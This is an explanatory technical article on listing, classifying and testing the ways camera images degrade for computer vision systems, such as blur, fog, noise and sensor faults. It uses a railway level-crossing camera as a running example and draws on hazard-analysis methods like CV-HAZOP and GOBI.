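# Degradation Modes of Computer Vision Systems: Listing, Measuring and Testing Them

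## How a camera image is formed and what can spoil it

Computer vision is the use of software to extract information from images. A vision system consists of a camera and software that makes decisions from its images, such as whether a pedestrian is standing in front of a car. The software is usually a neural network, a model that learns from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer, and it works best on images that resemble those examples. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021), which covers research from 2012 to 2021, reports that accuracy often drops by as much as 30 to 40 percent on naturally degraded images.

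A degradation mode is a distinct way in which the input image loses or distorts information that the task needs. Fog and a smeared lens are examples. Which modes can occur depends on how the image is formed. Suppose a railway mounts a fixed camera at a level crossing, and its software must detect people on the track.

### From the light source to the model

*CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, treats image formation as a flow of information. The scene contains all the information the software needs. Light has to carry it from a source, through a medium (usually air), off one or more objects and into the camera, which turns it into numbers for an algorithm to interpret. Each step can erase or distort some of the information, and later stages can at best guess at what was lost. The paper attributes each difficulty to the place where it first arises, although the harm shows only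 in the algorithm's output. Testers benefit from doing the same. If a drop of water on the lens hides a child, the software misses the child, but retraining the software may be the wrong repair.

At the crossing, the chain starts with the sun or a floodlight. Light stronger than the designers expected overexposes whatever it falls on, so a person in a pale coat cannot be told apart from the concrete behind them. The light then passes through the air, where fog droplets scatter it and lower the contrast between a person and the background. The next link is the object itself. A dark coat reflects about as little light as the dark stones between the rails. Objects can also block the camera's view of each other, as when an equipment cabinet beside the track hides a person walking behind it.

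A camera forms an image in several stages. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, list how each part of a vehicle's colour camera can fail and what the failure does to the image, using a standard reliability method called failure modes and effects analysis. The lens gathers and focuses the light, and raindrops on the outer glass leave spots. The camera body protects the electronics, but condensation can get in. The Bayer filter, behind the lens, is a mosaic of tiny colour filters that the camera needs because its light receptors register only brightness. Each two-by-two block of receptors has two green filters, one red and one blue, and if the Bayer filter fails, the colours come out wrong. The image sensor converts the light at each receptor into an electrical charge and then into a number. A receptor that stops responding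 leaves a dot at the same place in every frame. Finally, the image signal processor, a specialised chip, estimates each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours, reduces noise, sharpens the image and usually compresses it. If the noise reduction fails, the noise stays in the image that the software receives.

The image then travels to a computer, in this case down a cable to one in the cabinet. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) note in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that bit errors are one cause of impulse noise, a scatter of wrongly coloured pixels. The algorithm at the end of the chain can also lose information, for instance by rounding.

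Ceccarelli and Secci record whether each camera failure results in no image or an altered one. A layer of ice on the lens alters the image, while ice damage to the camera body can stop the camera. Altered images are usually the greater worry for an evaluator because the software keeps returning answers as usual, whereas a missing image is easy to notice.

Degradations from different stages can look alike, so *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each one by both the stage that produces it and its visual effect. Its main example is blur. Defocus blur depends on the aperture, the object's distance and the focus control. Motion blur depends on how far something moves while the shutter is open. Smoothing by the image signal processor is often the same across the whole frame and does not depend on the scene. Becker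 and colleagues argue that a detector that copes with one of these may fail on another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite older work that supports this, in which further training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. At the crossing, the three would also need different repairs, since a technician can refocus a lens or shorten an exposure but would have to change the processor's settings to correct excessive smoothing.

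### Chance, unhelpful people and attackers

Bad input can arise by chance, from people who do not cooperate with the camera, or from people who attack it, and a tester should keep these three origins apart. Degradations with different origins can enter at the same stage. Mud thrown up by a passing lorry and a vandal's spray paint both block the view at the lens, but the vandal picks the time and place.

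Weather, motion, dirt and wear can all spoil an image by chance. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the sensor faults of self-driving cars by root cause into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus a fifth group in which several causes act together. At the crossing, a loose bracket could cause a calibration fault, because the camera would no longer point where the software assumes. They also relate these groups to two safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers equipment that malfunctions, which includes hardware, calibration and software faults. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, and they place fog, rain and glare there. The distinction also applies to level crossings, although neither standard was written for them. A repair crew can fix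 a cracked lens, but dealing with fog requires a better design or a rule about when the railway must stop relying on the camera.

Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described three kinds of face recognition subject to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Cooperative subjects knowingly look straight at the camera, as they would for a passport photo. Non-cooperative subjects may face in any direction. Uncooperative subjects hide their faces, for example with sunglasses or caps, and are the hardest to identify.

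The last two groups differ in intent. Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, describe non-cooperative people as filmed passively and mostly "oblivious to the presence of cameras", while the "deliberately uncooperative" avoid the camera, keep their heads down or change how their faces look. Both descriptions include hats and sunglasses, and a single frame of a traveller wearing sunglasses against the sun may look the same as one of a bank robber wearing them to avoid recognition. However, an uncooperative person can choose whatever works best and keep doing it. Grother and colleagues warn that such techniques can be completely effective if the person knows where the cameras are; otherwise, evasion takes continuous effort. Cooperation also comes in degrees, because a video screen near the camera can draw people's eyes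 towards it.

The distinction between non-cooperative and uncooperative people matters for reading test results. NIST's 2017 report left evasion out, and *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, a slide deck by Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), again lists the detection of uncooperative actions and evasion as out of scope. The best miss rate on sports-arena video fell from 24 percent in the 2015 test to 3 percent in the 2024 test, but both tests measured people who were not trying to hide. At the crossing, where the software looks for bodies rather than faces, a walker bent over a shoelace is non-cooperative, while a trespasser who stays behind the cabinet until the last moment is uncooperative.

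An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to the image or the scene to cause an error in the model. Drenkow and colleagues describe a natural corruption as a rare but genuine product of the environment, the sensor or the processing, and the usual adversarial attack as an intervention on the finished image. Attackers can also intervene earlier in the imaging chain. For example, Liao, Yan and colleagues study electromagnetic signals that distort what a vehicle's camera captures.

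### Two meanings of robustness

Researchers call a system robust when it keeps working on bad input. They measure robustness in two quite different ways, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give formulas for both. Here f is the model, x is an image, y is the correct answer and P is the probability over images from ordinary use. Plain accuracy is P(f(x) = y).

Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy on degraded images, E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)]. Here c is a corruption, such as fog or noise, that the tester applies to the original image x to produce a worse image c(x). E_c is the average over a chosen set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world.

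Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the most damaging pattern of small changes to the pixel values within a size limit, called the budget. It is the minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ < b, of P(f(x + δ) = y), where δ is the pattern of changes, ‖δ‖ is its size (often the largest change to any one pixel) and b is the budget.

Two toy detectors show how much the scores can differ. The example counts only images with a person in them, so accuracy is the share of people found.

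Detector A adds up 10,000 pixel values, half with weight +1 and half with weight −1, and reports a person if the total is above zero. Every person in the test gives a total between 5,000 and 9,000. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 10 grey levels mostly cancels out. It typically changes the total by 10 × √10,000 = 1,000, and would bring a total of 5,000 down to zero or below only about three times in ten million. Fog or low light that cuts all contrast to a fifth reduces a total of 5,000 to 1,000, which is still above zero. An attacker can make A miss every person with a much smaller change. Lowering every pixel with weight +1 by one grey level and raising every pixel with weight −1 by one takes 10,000 off the total, which puts every person below zero.

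Detector B compares the average brightness of a person-shaped region with that of its surroundings, and reports a person if they differ by more than 10 grey levels. People in the test differ from the background by 40 levels. The one-level attack can reduce this difference only to 38, and noise averages out, so B still finds everyone in both cases. Fog and low light cut contrast to a fifth, which reduces the difference to 8, so B misses everyone in those conditions.

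| Share of people found | Noise | Fog | Low light | Average over the three | One-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Detector B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

Detector A fails because many tiny changes that all push the same way add up, whereas random ones cancel. Detector B fails because fog changes the image far more than the attacker is allowed to. Real systems are less clear-cut, but they too can have one kind of robustness without the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a model trained with Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already got round, and found that its predictions were still substantially steadier under common small changes.

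The average depends on the weights. If the crossing's images are noisy 90 percent of the time, dark 8 percent and foggy 2 percent, detector B's score rises from 33 to 90 percent, although it still misses every person in fog. The definition uses real-world frequencies as weights, but the paper's own benchmark, ImageNet-C, weights its 15 corruption types equally. Equal weights suit a safety test better because rare conditions still have a visible effect on the average, but the resulting score does not predict accuracy in service.

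The adversarial formula has the minimum outside the probability, so read literally it describes one pattern of changes for all images. Most attack tests instead let the attacker tailor a new pattern to each image. Suppose the test for detector A also includes an equal number of empty scenes, with totals between −9,000 and −5,000. The single pattern that hides all the people pushes the empty scenes further below zero, so the detector still classifies them correctly and accuracy is 50 percent. Tailored patterns reduce it to zero. Adversarial accuracy is hard to interpret unless the report states which version the testers used.

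Neither formula covers uncooperative people well. They choose what they do, so an average over natural frequencies understates the problem. A hood changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a small perturbation budget excludes it. Uncooperative behavior therefore needs separate test cases.

### Why testing needs a list

Testing a great many images cannot replace the classification, as Zendel and colleagues show with a calculation. An 8-bit pixel takes one of 256 values, so a grey image of 640 by 480 pixels has 256^(640×480) possible versions, which is about 10^739,811. At 25 frames a second, the crossing camera produces fewer than 10^9 images in a year. Most of the possible images are meaningless static, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

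Software testers usually divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups the system should handle alike, and test a representative of each. These classes are hard to define for images because nobody can mathematically specify the set of all pictures that show a tree. Zendel and colleagues instead rely on what experts know to be difficult. They call an element or relation in a scene, camera or program a visual hazard if it is known to give vision software trouble, and they search for hazards at each stage of the chain with guide words such as "more" and "less". Testers can use the resulting list to find relevant hazards missing from their test images and to spot redundant images, since a thousand frames from one sunny afternoon at the crossing may cover hardly more of the list than ten.

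The method depends on how well the classes are defined. If the list had a single entry for "blur", a crossing camera tested only on defocus would pass, even though the test had not covered the motion blur of a fast cyclist at dusk.

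## Drawing up the list of degradations

A tester can draw up a list of degradation modes in three steps: decide what the test will cover, list the degradations within that scope, and sort them into groups. Researchers have published methods for each step, but all of these methods leave some decisions to the tester's judgement.

### Setting the boundary

Whether a degradation belongs on the list depends on what the system is for. Zendel and colleagues therefore have evaluators write down the intent and the domain of the task before they look at any hazards. The intent is what the software should achieve. The domain is the range of conditions in which it should work reliably, including places, light, weather and traffic. Engineers often call these the operating conditions, and road-vehicle standards use the term operational design domain.

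Their own worked example was stereo vision, in which software compares the images from two cameras to calculate the distance to each point. The domain was indoor rooms and outdoor roads, including snow, fog and rain. To keep the analysis small, they assumed grey images, perfectly synchronised cameras, and software that ignores earlier frames. The last assumption let them disregard many timing faults, but the designers of a system that follows people from frame to frame would have to include them.

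For the level crossing, suppose the camera has a focal length of 4 mm and pixels 3 micrometres wide, and sits on a mast 6 m above the ground. It has to find people between 5 and 80 m away along the ground, by day and, with a floodlight, by night. At 80 m, each pixel covers 80 × 0.003 / 4 = 0.06 m, so an adult 1.7 m tall is only about 28 pixels high. The list should therefore include anything that removes fine detail, such as heavy compression or a slight loss of focus. A person 5 m from the mast is roughly 220 pixels high, but the camera looks down on them at about 45 degrees, so the list also needs entries for viewing angle.

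The evaluator must also define failure. Here the system fails if an image shows a person on the track and the software reports nobody. A false alarm is a less dangerous failure, but it may stop a train. The definition affects what goes on the list. If the railway counted a miss only when the software lost a person for two seconds or more, a single damaged frame would not matter. Because false alarms count, the list has to include conditions that make a person seem to be there as well as those that hide one.

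Operating conditions also determine whether a condition is rare or outside the system's scope. Drenkow and colleagues count only rare but possible conditions as natural corruptions, such as snow in Egypt or Florida. Poor results on snowy images count against the system if the railway's operating conditions include snow, however seldom it falls. If they exclude it, those images come from a different distribution of scenes, and a failure on them does not show that the system falls short of its specification.

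Excluded conditions can still occur. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, a doctoral thesis that includes the work on CV-HAZOP, recommends adding negative test cases. These are inputs outside the specification, for which the correct response is to report a failure. Without them, a system that guesses when it cannot see may score higher than one that reports a failure, and never lower. At the crossing, no camera can find a person at 80 m in fog that hides everything beyond 30 m. This fog condition should stay on the list, with a warning to the railway as the correct response.

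### Generating entries with guide words

Zendel and colleagues took their method from the chemical industry, where engineers have used hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, since the 1970s. A team of specialists divides a plant into parts and lists the parameters of each part, such as the flow through a pipe. The team then combines each parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and works out what "no flow" or "reverse flow" would mean and whether it would be dangerous. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that HAZOP assumes problems arise only when something deviates from the design intent.

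Zendel and colleagues also considered the part-by-part failure analysis that Ceccarelli and Secci later applied to cameras, and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. They preferred HAZOP because it is feasible when analysts know little about the system at the start, and because its guide words give them ideas. HAZOP also suits vision systems because it can identify hazards that don't involve a fault, such as a dark coat that makes its wearer hard to see.

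In CV-HAZOP, a location is one part of the chain from light to decision. The seven locations are light sources, the medium, single objects, interactions between several objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Parameters describe the state of a location. The medium, for example, has transparency, spectrum (how strongly it absorbs each colour), texture (such as ripples from uneven density), wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. Seven of the 17 guide words are standard in HAZOP, and the other ten were adapted or added for vision. Five of those ten describe space, such as "close/remote", and five describe time, such as "early/late" and "faster/slower".

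The seven locations have 52 parameters, and 52 × 17 gives 884 combinations. At least three authors worked through each location. Each had to look for at least one meaning for every combination, and they then compared and discussed their results. Some combinations made no sense, such as "close" and "remote" applied to the camera's electronics. Others had several meanings, so the 884 combinations produced 947 meaningful entries. Each entry gives a meaning, its consequence and the resulting hazard. For instance, "close" applied to the reflectance of objects means that a reflecting object is nearer to the camera than expected. The consequence is that its reflections look larger, and the hazard is that the software mistakes the mirrored scene for a real one.

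Six guide words applied to the crossing camera show how varied the results can be.

| Guide word | What it changes | Meaning at the crossing | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Intensity of the light source | The floodlight fails at night | People and background are equally black |
| More | Particles in the medium | Fog fills the air | Distant people fade first |
| Less | Reflectance of an object | A walker wears a dark coat | The coat matches the stones between the rails |
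| Part of | Positions of several objects | The equipment cabinet hides a walker's legs | Only the head and chest show |
| Faster | Movement of an object | A cyclist rides across | The cyclist smears sideways |
| Late | Delivery of frames by the electronics | Frames reach the computer a second late | The image is sharp but out of date |

A tester who looked only for visibly degraded images would miss the delayed frames, because each frame looks perfect, and the dark coat, because the camera has recorded the scene accurately. The delay matters because a person walking at 1.4 m per second can step from safe ground onto the track within a second. For the failed floodlight, the railway has to go back to the boundary and decide whether the software should still find people in the dark or only raise an alarm.

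### Narrowing the list and checking a test set against it

Most generic entries do not apply to a given task. Zendel calls the work of adapting the checklist "concretization". People who know the application reread every entry, discard those that do not fit, and reword the rest where needed. For the stereo task, six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 289 relevant and 552 not applicable. They reworded about a fifth of the relevant entries to make them more specific. They could not decide on the other 106 entries from the images without more background knowledge. A railway that logs camera settings and lamp failures should be able to settle more of these undecided cases.

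The checklist later grew to 1,470 entries. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) kept 954 of them as a set of safety-related image changes. It dropped the entries about the algorithm, for instance, because those change the program and not the picture. It also used the checklist in reverse, starting from a possible image change and identifying the corresponding place in the chain, the parameter affected and the guide word that describes the change. Testers can do the same to check whether an effect in an image-editing tool represents anything that could happen at the crossing.

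Evaluators can use a list of relevant hazards to measure a test set's coverage, which is the share of those hazards that the set contains. Zendel and colleagues had the experts search three stereo data sets for the 289 hazards. The two Middlebury sets show indoor scenes, while KITTI shows roads filmed from a car. The last column gives each set's coverage, calculated as the number of different hazards found divided by 289.

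| Data set | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Different hazards found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

The experts marked hazards in 62 of the 194 KITTI pairs, but they only had to mark each hazard once per data set, so more pairs may contain hazards. The coverage figures also depend on the 106 undecided entries. If all of them were relevant and absent from KITTI, its coverage would fall from 26 to 19 percent. The hazards the experts found mainly involved overexposure, underexposure, surfaces without texture, and objects that hide others. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and interacting light sources did not appear in any of the three sets. Light sources interact every night at the crossing, where the headlamps of a waiting car mix with the floodlight.

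Zendel and colleagues then tested whether the marked areas were harder for software. They ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity, the shift between the two images from which the software calculates distance, was missing or more than two pixels off. They compared the error rates in four areas: the outline of each marked hazard, a box of the same size in the same place, a box of the same size in a random place, and the whole image. The random boxes were a control, in case small areas had high error rates regardless of their content.

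In all 18 pairings of an algorithm with a data set, the error rate was higher inside the outlines than in the whole image, ranging from 1.05 to 2.23 times the whole-image rate and typically about 1.6 times. Error rates in boxes around the hazards were close to those inside the outlines, and error rates in random boxes were close to those in the whole image. Zendel reports that the difference is statistically significant. The KITTI results are less reliable because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances also performs poorly on reflections and very dark surfaces. The scanner covered only 37 percent of the pixels inside the outlines.

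This is good evidence that experts who use the checklist pick out areas hard for software. It does not show how much the checklist contributes to that skill, because no comparison group of experts marked difficult areas without it. The six algorithms were also hand-designed matching methods, not neural networks, so different areas might be hard for a modern person detector. A test confined to hazards on the list also cannot reveal hazards missing from it.

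### Adding hazards from recordings

Guide words are limited by the analysts' imagination. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) combines them with a search through real recordings to identify road hazards that an automated vehicle has to recognise. The method is called GOBI (guideword- and ontology-based hazard identification). An ontology is a structured vocabulary of the things in a domain and the relations between them, and GOBI's includes cars, trailers, traffic lights, pedestrians and weather. Czarnecki finds the standards for operating conditions a useful start but says that the method needs far more detail than they provide.

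Analysts combine the entities in the ontology with nearly a hundred guide words, which are more concrete than those of CV-HAZOP. They include "obscured", "unsecured", "vandalized" and "exploding". Exploding manholes are a real hazard, and New York City's fire department had nearly 4,000 dispatches for manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018. After discarding implausible combinations, the analysts study the causes and risks of each hazard and look for public videos or images of it, mostly from dashboard cameras. They check that the footage is authentic, for example by comparing it with news reports, and label what it shows. If a recording contains something new, they add it to the ontology or the list of hazards and may have to relabel older recordings.

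The catalogue has about 350 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. Only about 100 of the conditions came from the initial pass with guide words, even though OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped to suggest candidates. The remaining 70 percent or so came from the recordings. These proportions somewhat understate the contribution of the guide words, because many of the later additions are narrower versions of existing categories.

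The GOBI catalogue includes vehicles stuck on raised crossings and people trapped between level-crossing gates. For the crossing camera, its entries on glare from the sun and headlights, whiteouts, pedestrians in costumes, people in unusual poses and people carrying unusual objects are at least as useful. But many entries describe dangers that are clearly visible on camera, such as a burning manhole. The tester should keep the entries for conditions that make a person on the track harder to find or that produce something resembling a person.

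GOBI covers only hazards outside the vehicle, so it does not replace the two CV-HAZOP locations for the camera. People like to share recordings of striking events, which makes rare hazards easier to find, but Czarnecki warns that the number of clips does not indicate how often a hazard occurs. For example, clips of people riding on the outside of cars are easy to find, but clips of an earthquake during a bridge crossing are rare. People probably seldom share footage in which nothing is recognisable, so dense fog, near-total darkness and camera faults may be underrepresented. Most of GOBI's recordings come from the United States and Canada, so a railway elsewhere should add local ones.

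Cameras of the same model can also differ from one another. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) draws on a list of noise factors that engineers compiled for car cameras from practical experience and expert advice. Its categories include the environment, wear and dirt from use, and piece-to-piece variation, such as a lens slightly out of line with the sensor. A railway with cameras at 200 crossings needs an entry for such variation, because testing one well-made camera doesn't show how the worst of the other 199 will perform.

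Some weaknesses come from training rather than from the image. Qi and colleagues applied HAZOP to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. They analysed the whole system, the process of developing the network, and the network's internal workings separately, because analysing only the whole system could not trace errors back to training. In the development process, they applied guide words to steps such as collecting and labelling data, and found that missing data and wrong labels could cause low accuracy. At the crossing, the guide word "part of" applied to data collection might mean that the training images include nobody in a wheelchair. This is not a degradation mode, because the image of a wheelchair user may be flawless. The tester should record it separately so that it isn't mistaken for an effect of the weather.

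### Sorting the entries

The simplest way to sort the list is by how the degraded image looks. Hendrycks and Dietterich group the corruptions in their ImageNet-C benchmark into noise, blur, weather and digital. These headings are easy to use but not very informative. "Digital" covers changes in contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion, which have little in common except that a computer can produce them. "Weather" includes brightness, although a badly adjusted camera can also make an image too bright.

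Drenkow and colleagues sort degradations by cause instead. They describe image formation with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The task determines which things the system must find, such as people, and which belong to the environment. The environment consists of appearance factors, such as weather and lighting, and distractors, such as objects that block the view. A sensor captures the scene, and a rendering step may then compress or otherwise change the picture before it reaches the software. A tester can make an unlikely value more common at one point in this chain without affecting anything before it. Adding sensor noise, for instance, doesn't change the weather or the people.

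Sorting degradations this way also shows where researchers have tested least. Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and counted 25 that focused on sensor effects such as noise, nine on the environment and seven on rendering. A railway that borrowed its tests from these studies would have many tests for grainy images but few for rain.

Becker and colleagues build on this causal view with a scheme that pairs stages with visible effects. The four stages are the environment; the sensor and optics; image processing, which includes rendering and compression; and the transfer of data through the rest of the system. The eleven effects are noise, blur, weather, compression, colour, illumination, geometry, resolution, occlusion, sharpness and contrast, and changes over time. They use only a few of the 44 possible pairs and condense these into twelve groups.

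| Group | Usual stage | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Sensor and optics | Grainy images at night |
| Blur | Sensor and optics | A lens out of focus |
| Resolution | Image processing | Software shrinks each frame to save time |
| Compression | Image processing | Blocky patches around distant people |
| Colour | Image processing | Faulty white balance gives everything an orange tint |
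| Brightness and exposure | Image processing | A wrong setting turns shadows black |
| Geometry | Image processing | Faulty lens correction stretches the frame |
| Weather | Environment | Fog or snow |
| Occlusion | Environment | Mud on the lens |
| Sharpness and contrast | Image processing | Processing flattens the contrast |
| System and transfer | Transfer | A damaged cable corrupts part of the frame |
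| Changes over time | Any | The image flickers under the floodlight |

Sorting degradations by appearance alone can hide differences in whom they affect. Defocus, motion blur and smoothing by the image processor all count as blur, but they affect different people at the crossing. Defocus may spoil the view of everyone beyond 40 m and nobody closer. Motion blur affects a cyclist but not a person standing still. Smoothing does most harm to people at 80 m, who have only 28 pixels to begin with. If a tester uses equal numbers of images for each type and reports a miss rate of 10 percent under "blur", the rate could be 30 percent for motion blur and zero for the other two, and the railway could not tell that cyclists are at risk.

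The twelve groups solve only part of this problem. Becker and colleagues put lens blur, motion blur and the effect of a damaged focus motor in one blur group because all three originate in the sensor and optics. They have no group for blur caused by image processing, so a tester would probably have to put excessive smoothing under sharpness and contrast. This separates smoothing from the other types but leaves defocus and motion blur together. A tester can separate those two by adding the location, parameter and guide word from CV-HAZOP to each entry. Motion blur from the cyclist would then be "object, movement, faster", and defocus would be "optics, focus, other than". The same labels would distinguish a fast cyclist from an exposure that is too long, which also causes motion blur but needs a different repair.

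The same name can also cover different image operations. Becker and colleagues found that the "Gaussian blur" in ImageNet-C and the one in a set of distortions from image-quality research use different settings, and that their severity levels do not match. Each entry should therefore name both the effect and the software that produces the test image.

None of these schemes has a single correct place for mixed cases. Becker and colleagues admit their assignments of these cases are conventions. They attribute white noise to both the sensor and image processing. They list occlusion as a group that usually comes from the environment, but their detailed mapping attributes an obstructed lens to the sensor and optics. Drenkow and colleagues count a change in contrast as a sensor effect, while Becker and colleagues count it as image processing. A failed floodlight is an environmental cause, but the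 group for brightness usually belongs to image processing. The dark coat does not clearly fit any group, because Becker and colleagues describe changes to a clean image, and the coat is part of the clean image.

Possenti and colleagues, who sort by root cause, let the same phenomenon appear in two categories if it acts through different mechanisms. Heat, for example, can deform a sensor, which is a hardware fault, or make the calibration drift over a long period, which is a calibration fault. Their rule suits the crossing better than forcing each phenomenon into one category, since the repairs differ, though it makes the list longer. The tester should state the chosen rule beside the results, because it affects any count of failures by cause. If mud on the lens is counted under environment rather than optics, the railway may blame the weather instead of sending someone to clean the lens.

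### Cost, duplicates and completeness

Listing hazards in this way takes a lot of expert time. The original CV-HAZOP analysis took a year, and adding a single guide word would have created 52 more combinations. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) reports that the number of combinations explodes in any HAZOP when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail. It also warns that results become questionable if the boundary is too wide or vague, and that success depends heavily on the analysts' ability and how well they work together. Narrowing the list takes less effort than creating it, and Zendel and colleagues suggest using earlier evaluations of similar tasks as templates. Language models can propose entries, as they did for GOBI. In Czarnecki's experience, they are less reliable for checking recordings, because vision-language models often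 misidentified objects or missed important details and people had to review their output.

A list can contain duplicates because different combinations can describe the same thing. At the crossing, "more" applied to particles in the air and "less" applied to the air's transparency can both mean fog. GOBI lists passing on the shoulder separately from overtaking on the shoulder, and a dump truck with a raised bucket separately from a dump truck driving with one. Duplicates waste time and distort coverage. If three of a list's ten entries mean fog, a test set that contains only fog covers 30 percent of the list. After the tester merges the three entries, the same test set covers one of eight, or 12.5 percent. CV-HAZOP contributors compare their results partly to remove duplicates. A reasonable rule for the crossing is to merge two entries if the same test image would represent both and the same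 repair would fix both. Fog from the weather and steam from a passing locomotive might look alike, but they should stay separate because the railway can do something about the steam.

No method can prove that the list is complete. Zendel writes that test data can never completely match the open world where autonomous systems operate, and that no mathematical description of a definitive data set exists. Czarnecki calls the GOBI catalogue incomplete. The CV-HAZOP checklist grew from 947 to 1,470 entries, which suggests that even a year of expert work left gaps, although some of the new entries may subdivide old ones.

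A railway can estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed by having two of them work separately. Suppose one finds 60 valid entries and the other finds 50, with 40 in common. The second analyst has found two thirds of the first analyst's entries. If the second analyst has also found two thirds of all hazards, the total is about 75. Together the two have found 70, so about five are missing. The calculation assumes that the analysts overlook things independently. Two engineers with the same training will probably overlook the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missing entries too low. The second analyst should therefore be someone with a different background, such as a track worker or a train driver.

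## Blur, noise, light and weather

An entry like "motion blur" or "fog" becomes testable once the tester gives it a number, such as a smear in pixels or a visibility in metres. Most of these numbers follow from a few properties of the camera. The crossing camera has a focal length f of 4 mm and pixels of width p = 0.003 mm, so each pixel covers an angle of p/f = 0.00075 radians, or 3 cm at a distance of 40 m. Suppose its aperture, the opening that lets in light, has a diameter D of 2 mm.

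### Defocus and motion blur

A lens focuses the light from each point of the scene to a point behind the lens. If the sensor sits slightly in front of or behind that point, the light spreads over a disc called the circle of confusion. The disc's diameter is the sensor's distance from the point of sharp focus multiplied by D/f, the aperture diameter divided by the focal length. If heat or vibration moves the crossing camera's lens by 0.03 mm, the disc is 0.03 × 2/4 = 0.015 mm across, or 5 pixels. The blur is about the same for everyone in view, because the lens focuses people 5 m and 80 m away at points only 0.003 mm apart. The typical error is to miss distant people, because they span fewer pixels. An adult half a metre wide spans about 67 pixels at 10 m but only 8 at 80 m, where a 5-pixel blur merges most of the body with the background.

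*Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (Goesele, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the nearest distance a lens can keep sharp while also keeping the far distance in focus. It is fD/(2c), where c is the diameter of the largest acceptable blur disc. If c is one pixel, this distance is 1.3 m for the crossing camera. A correctly focused camera therefore stays sharp from 5 to 80 m, and visible defocus in that range points to a fault.

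*Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices* (2026) supports the common shortcut of simulating defocus with a Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which nearer pixels count for more. It finds that this blur is almost identical to real defocus in ordinary cameras, though the analysis left out other lens errors. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, defocus of distant areas had the steepest effect of 23 corruptions, each tested at three strengths. Its average relative degradation rose from 18 percent at the light level to 182 percent at the high level.

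*Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives the motion blur of an object moving straight across the view as vTf/(dp) pixels, where v is the object's speed, T the exposure time, f the focal length, d the distance and p the pixel size. A cyclist crossing at 8 m/s, 40 m from the camera, smears over about 9 pixels at an exposure of 33 ms. From the side, the rider's torso is about 30 cm deep, or 10 pixels, so nearly all of it mixes with the background. At 5 ms the smear is about 1 pixel. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s at the same distance smears over only 1.5 pixels even at 33 ms. The blur removes detail only along the direction of travel, so the cyclist's front and back edges disappear while the top of the helmet stays fairly sharp.

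*Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (Feng and Zhou, 2026) measured how movement affects detection in real recordings from a car. Feng and Zhou trained YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, on the colour frames and calculated each object's speed from its labelled positions in successive frames. In low light, the detector found 43 percent of nearly static medium-sized objects but only 19 percent of those that moved more than 20 pixels in 33 ms. The cyclist at the crossing would move faster than that in the image when within about 18 m of the camera.

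Blur is probably not the only reason fast objects are missed more often. In well-lit frames, where shorter exposures normally reduce blur, the share of objects found still fell with speed, from about 77 to 11 percent, although the fastest group contained just 114 objects. Fast objects in video from a moving car tend to be close to it and near the edge of the frame, which may make them harder to detect even without blur.

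A tester who has no sharp copy of an image can estimate its blur from the variance of the Laplacian, a measure of how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. *LOVON* (2025), a navigation system for a legged robot, replaces frames that are too blurred by this measure with the last good one, which increased the share of usable frames by about 25 percent. The crossing should not reuse old frames this way, because one could show an empty track after someone has stepped onto it. Noise also raises the Laplacian variance, so a frame that is both noisy and blurred may pass as sharp.

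### Noise and the cost of a short exposure

Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that receives N of them on average varies by about √N from one frame to the next. This variation is called shot noise. The sensor's circuits add read noise, with a standard deviation of σ electrons. If every photon releases one electron, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is N/√(N + σ²). Goesele and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an image is acceptable at an SNR of 10 and excellent at 40.

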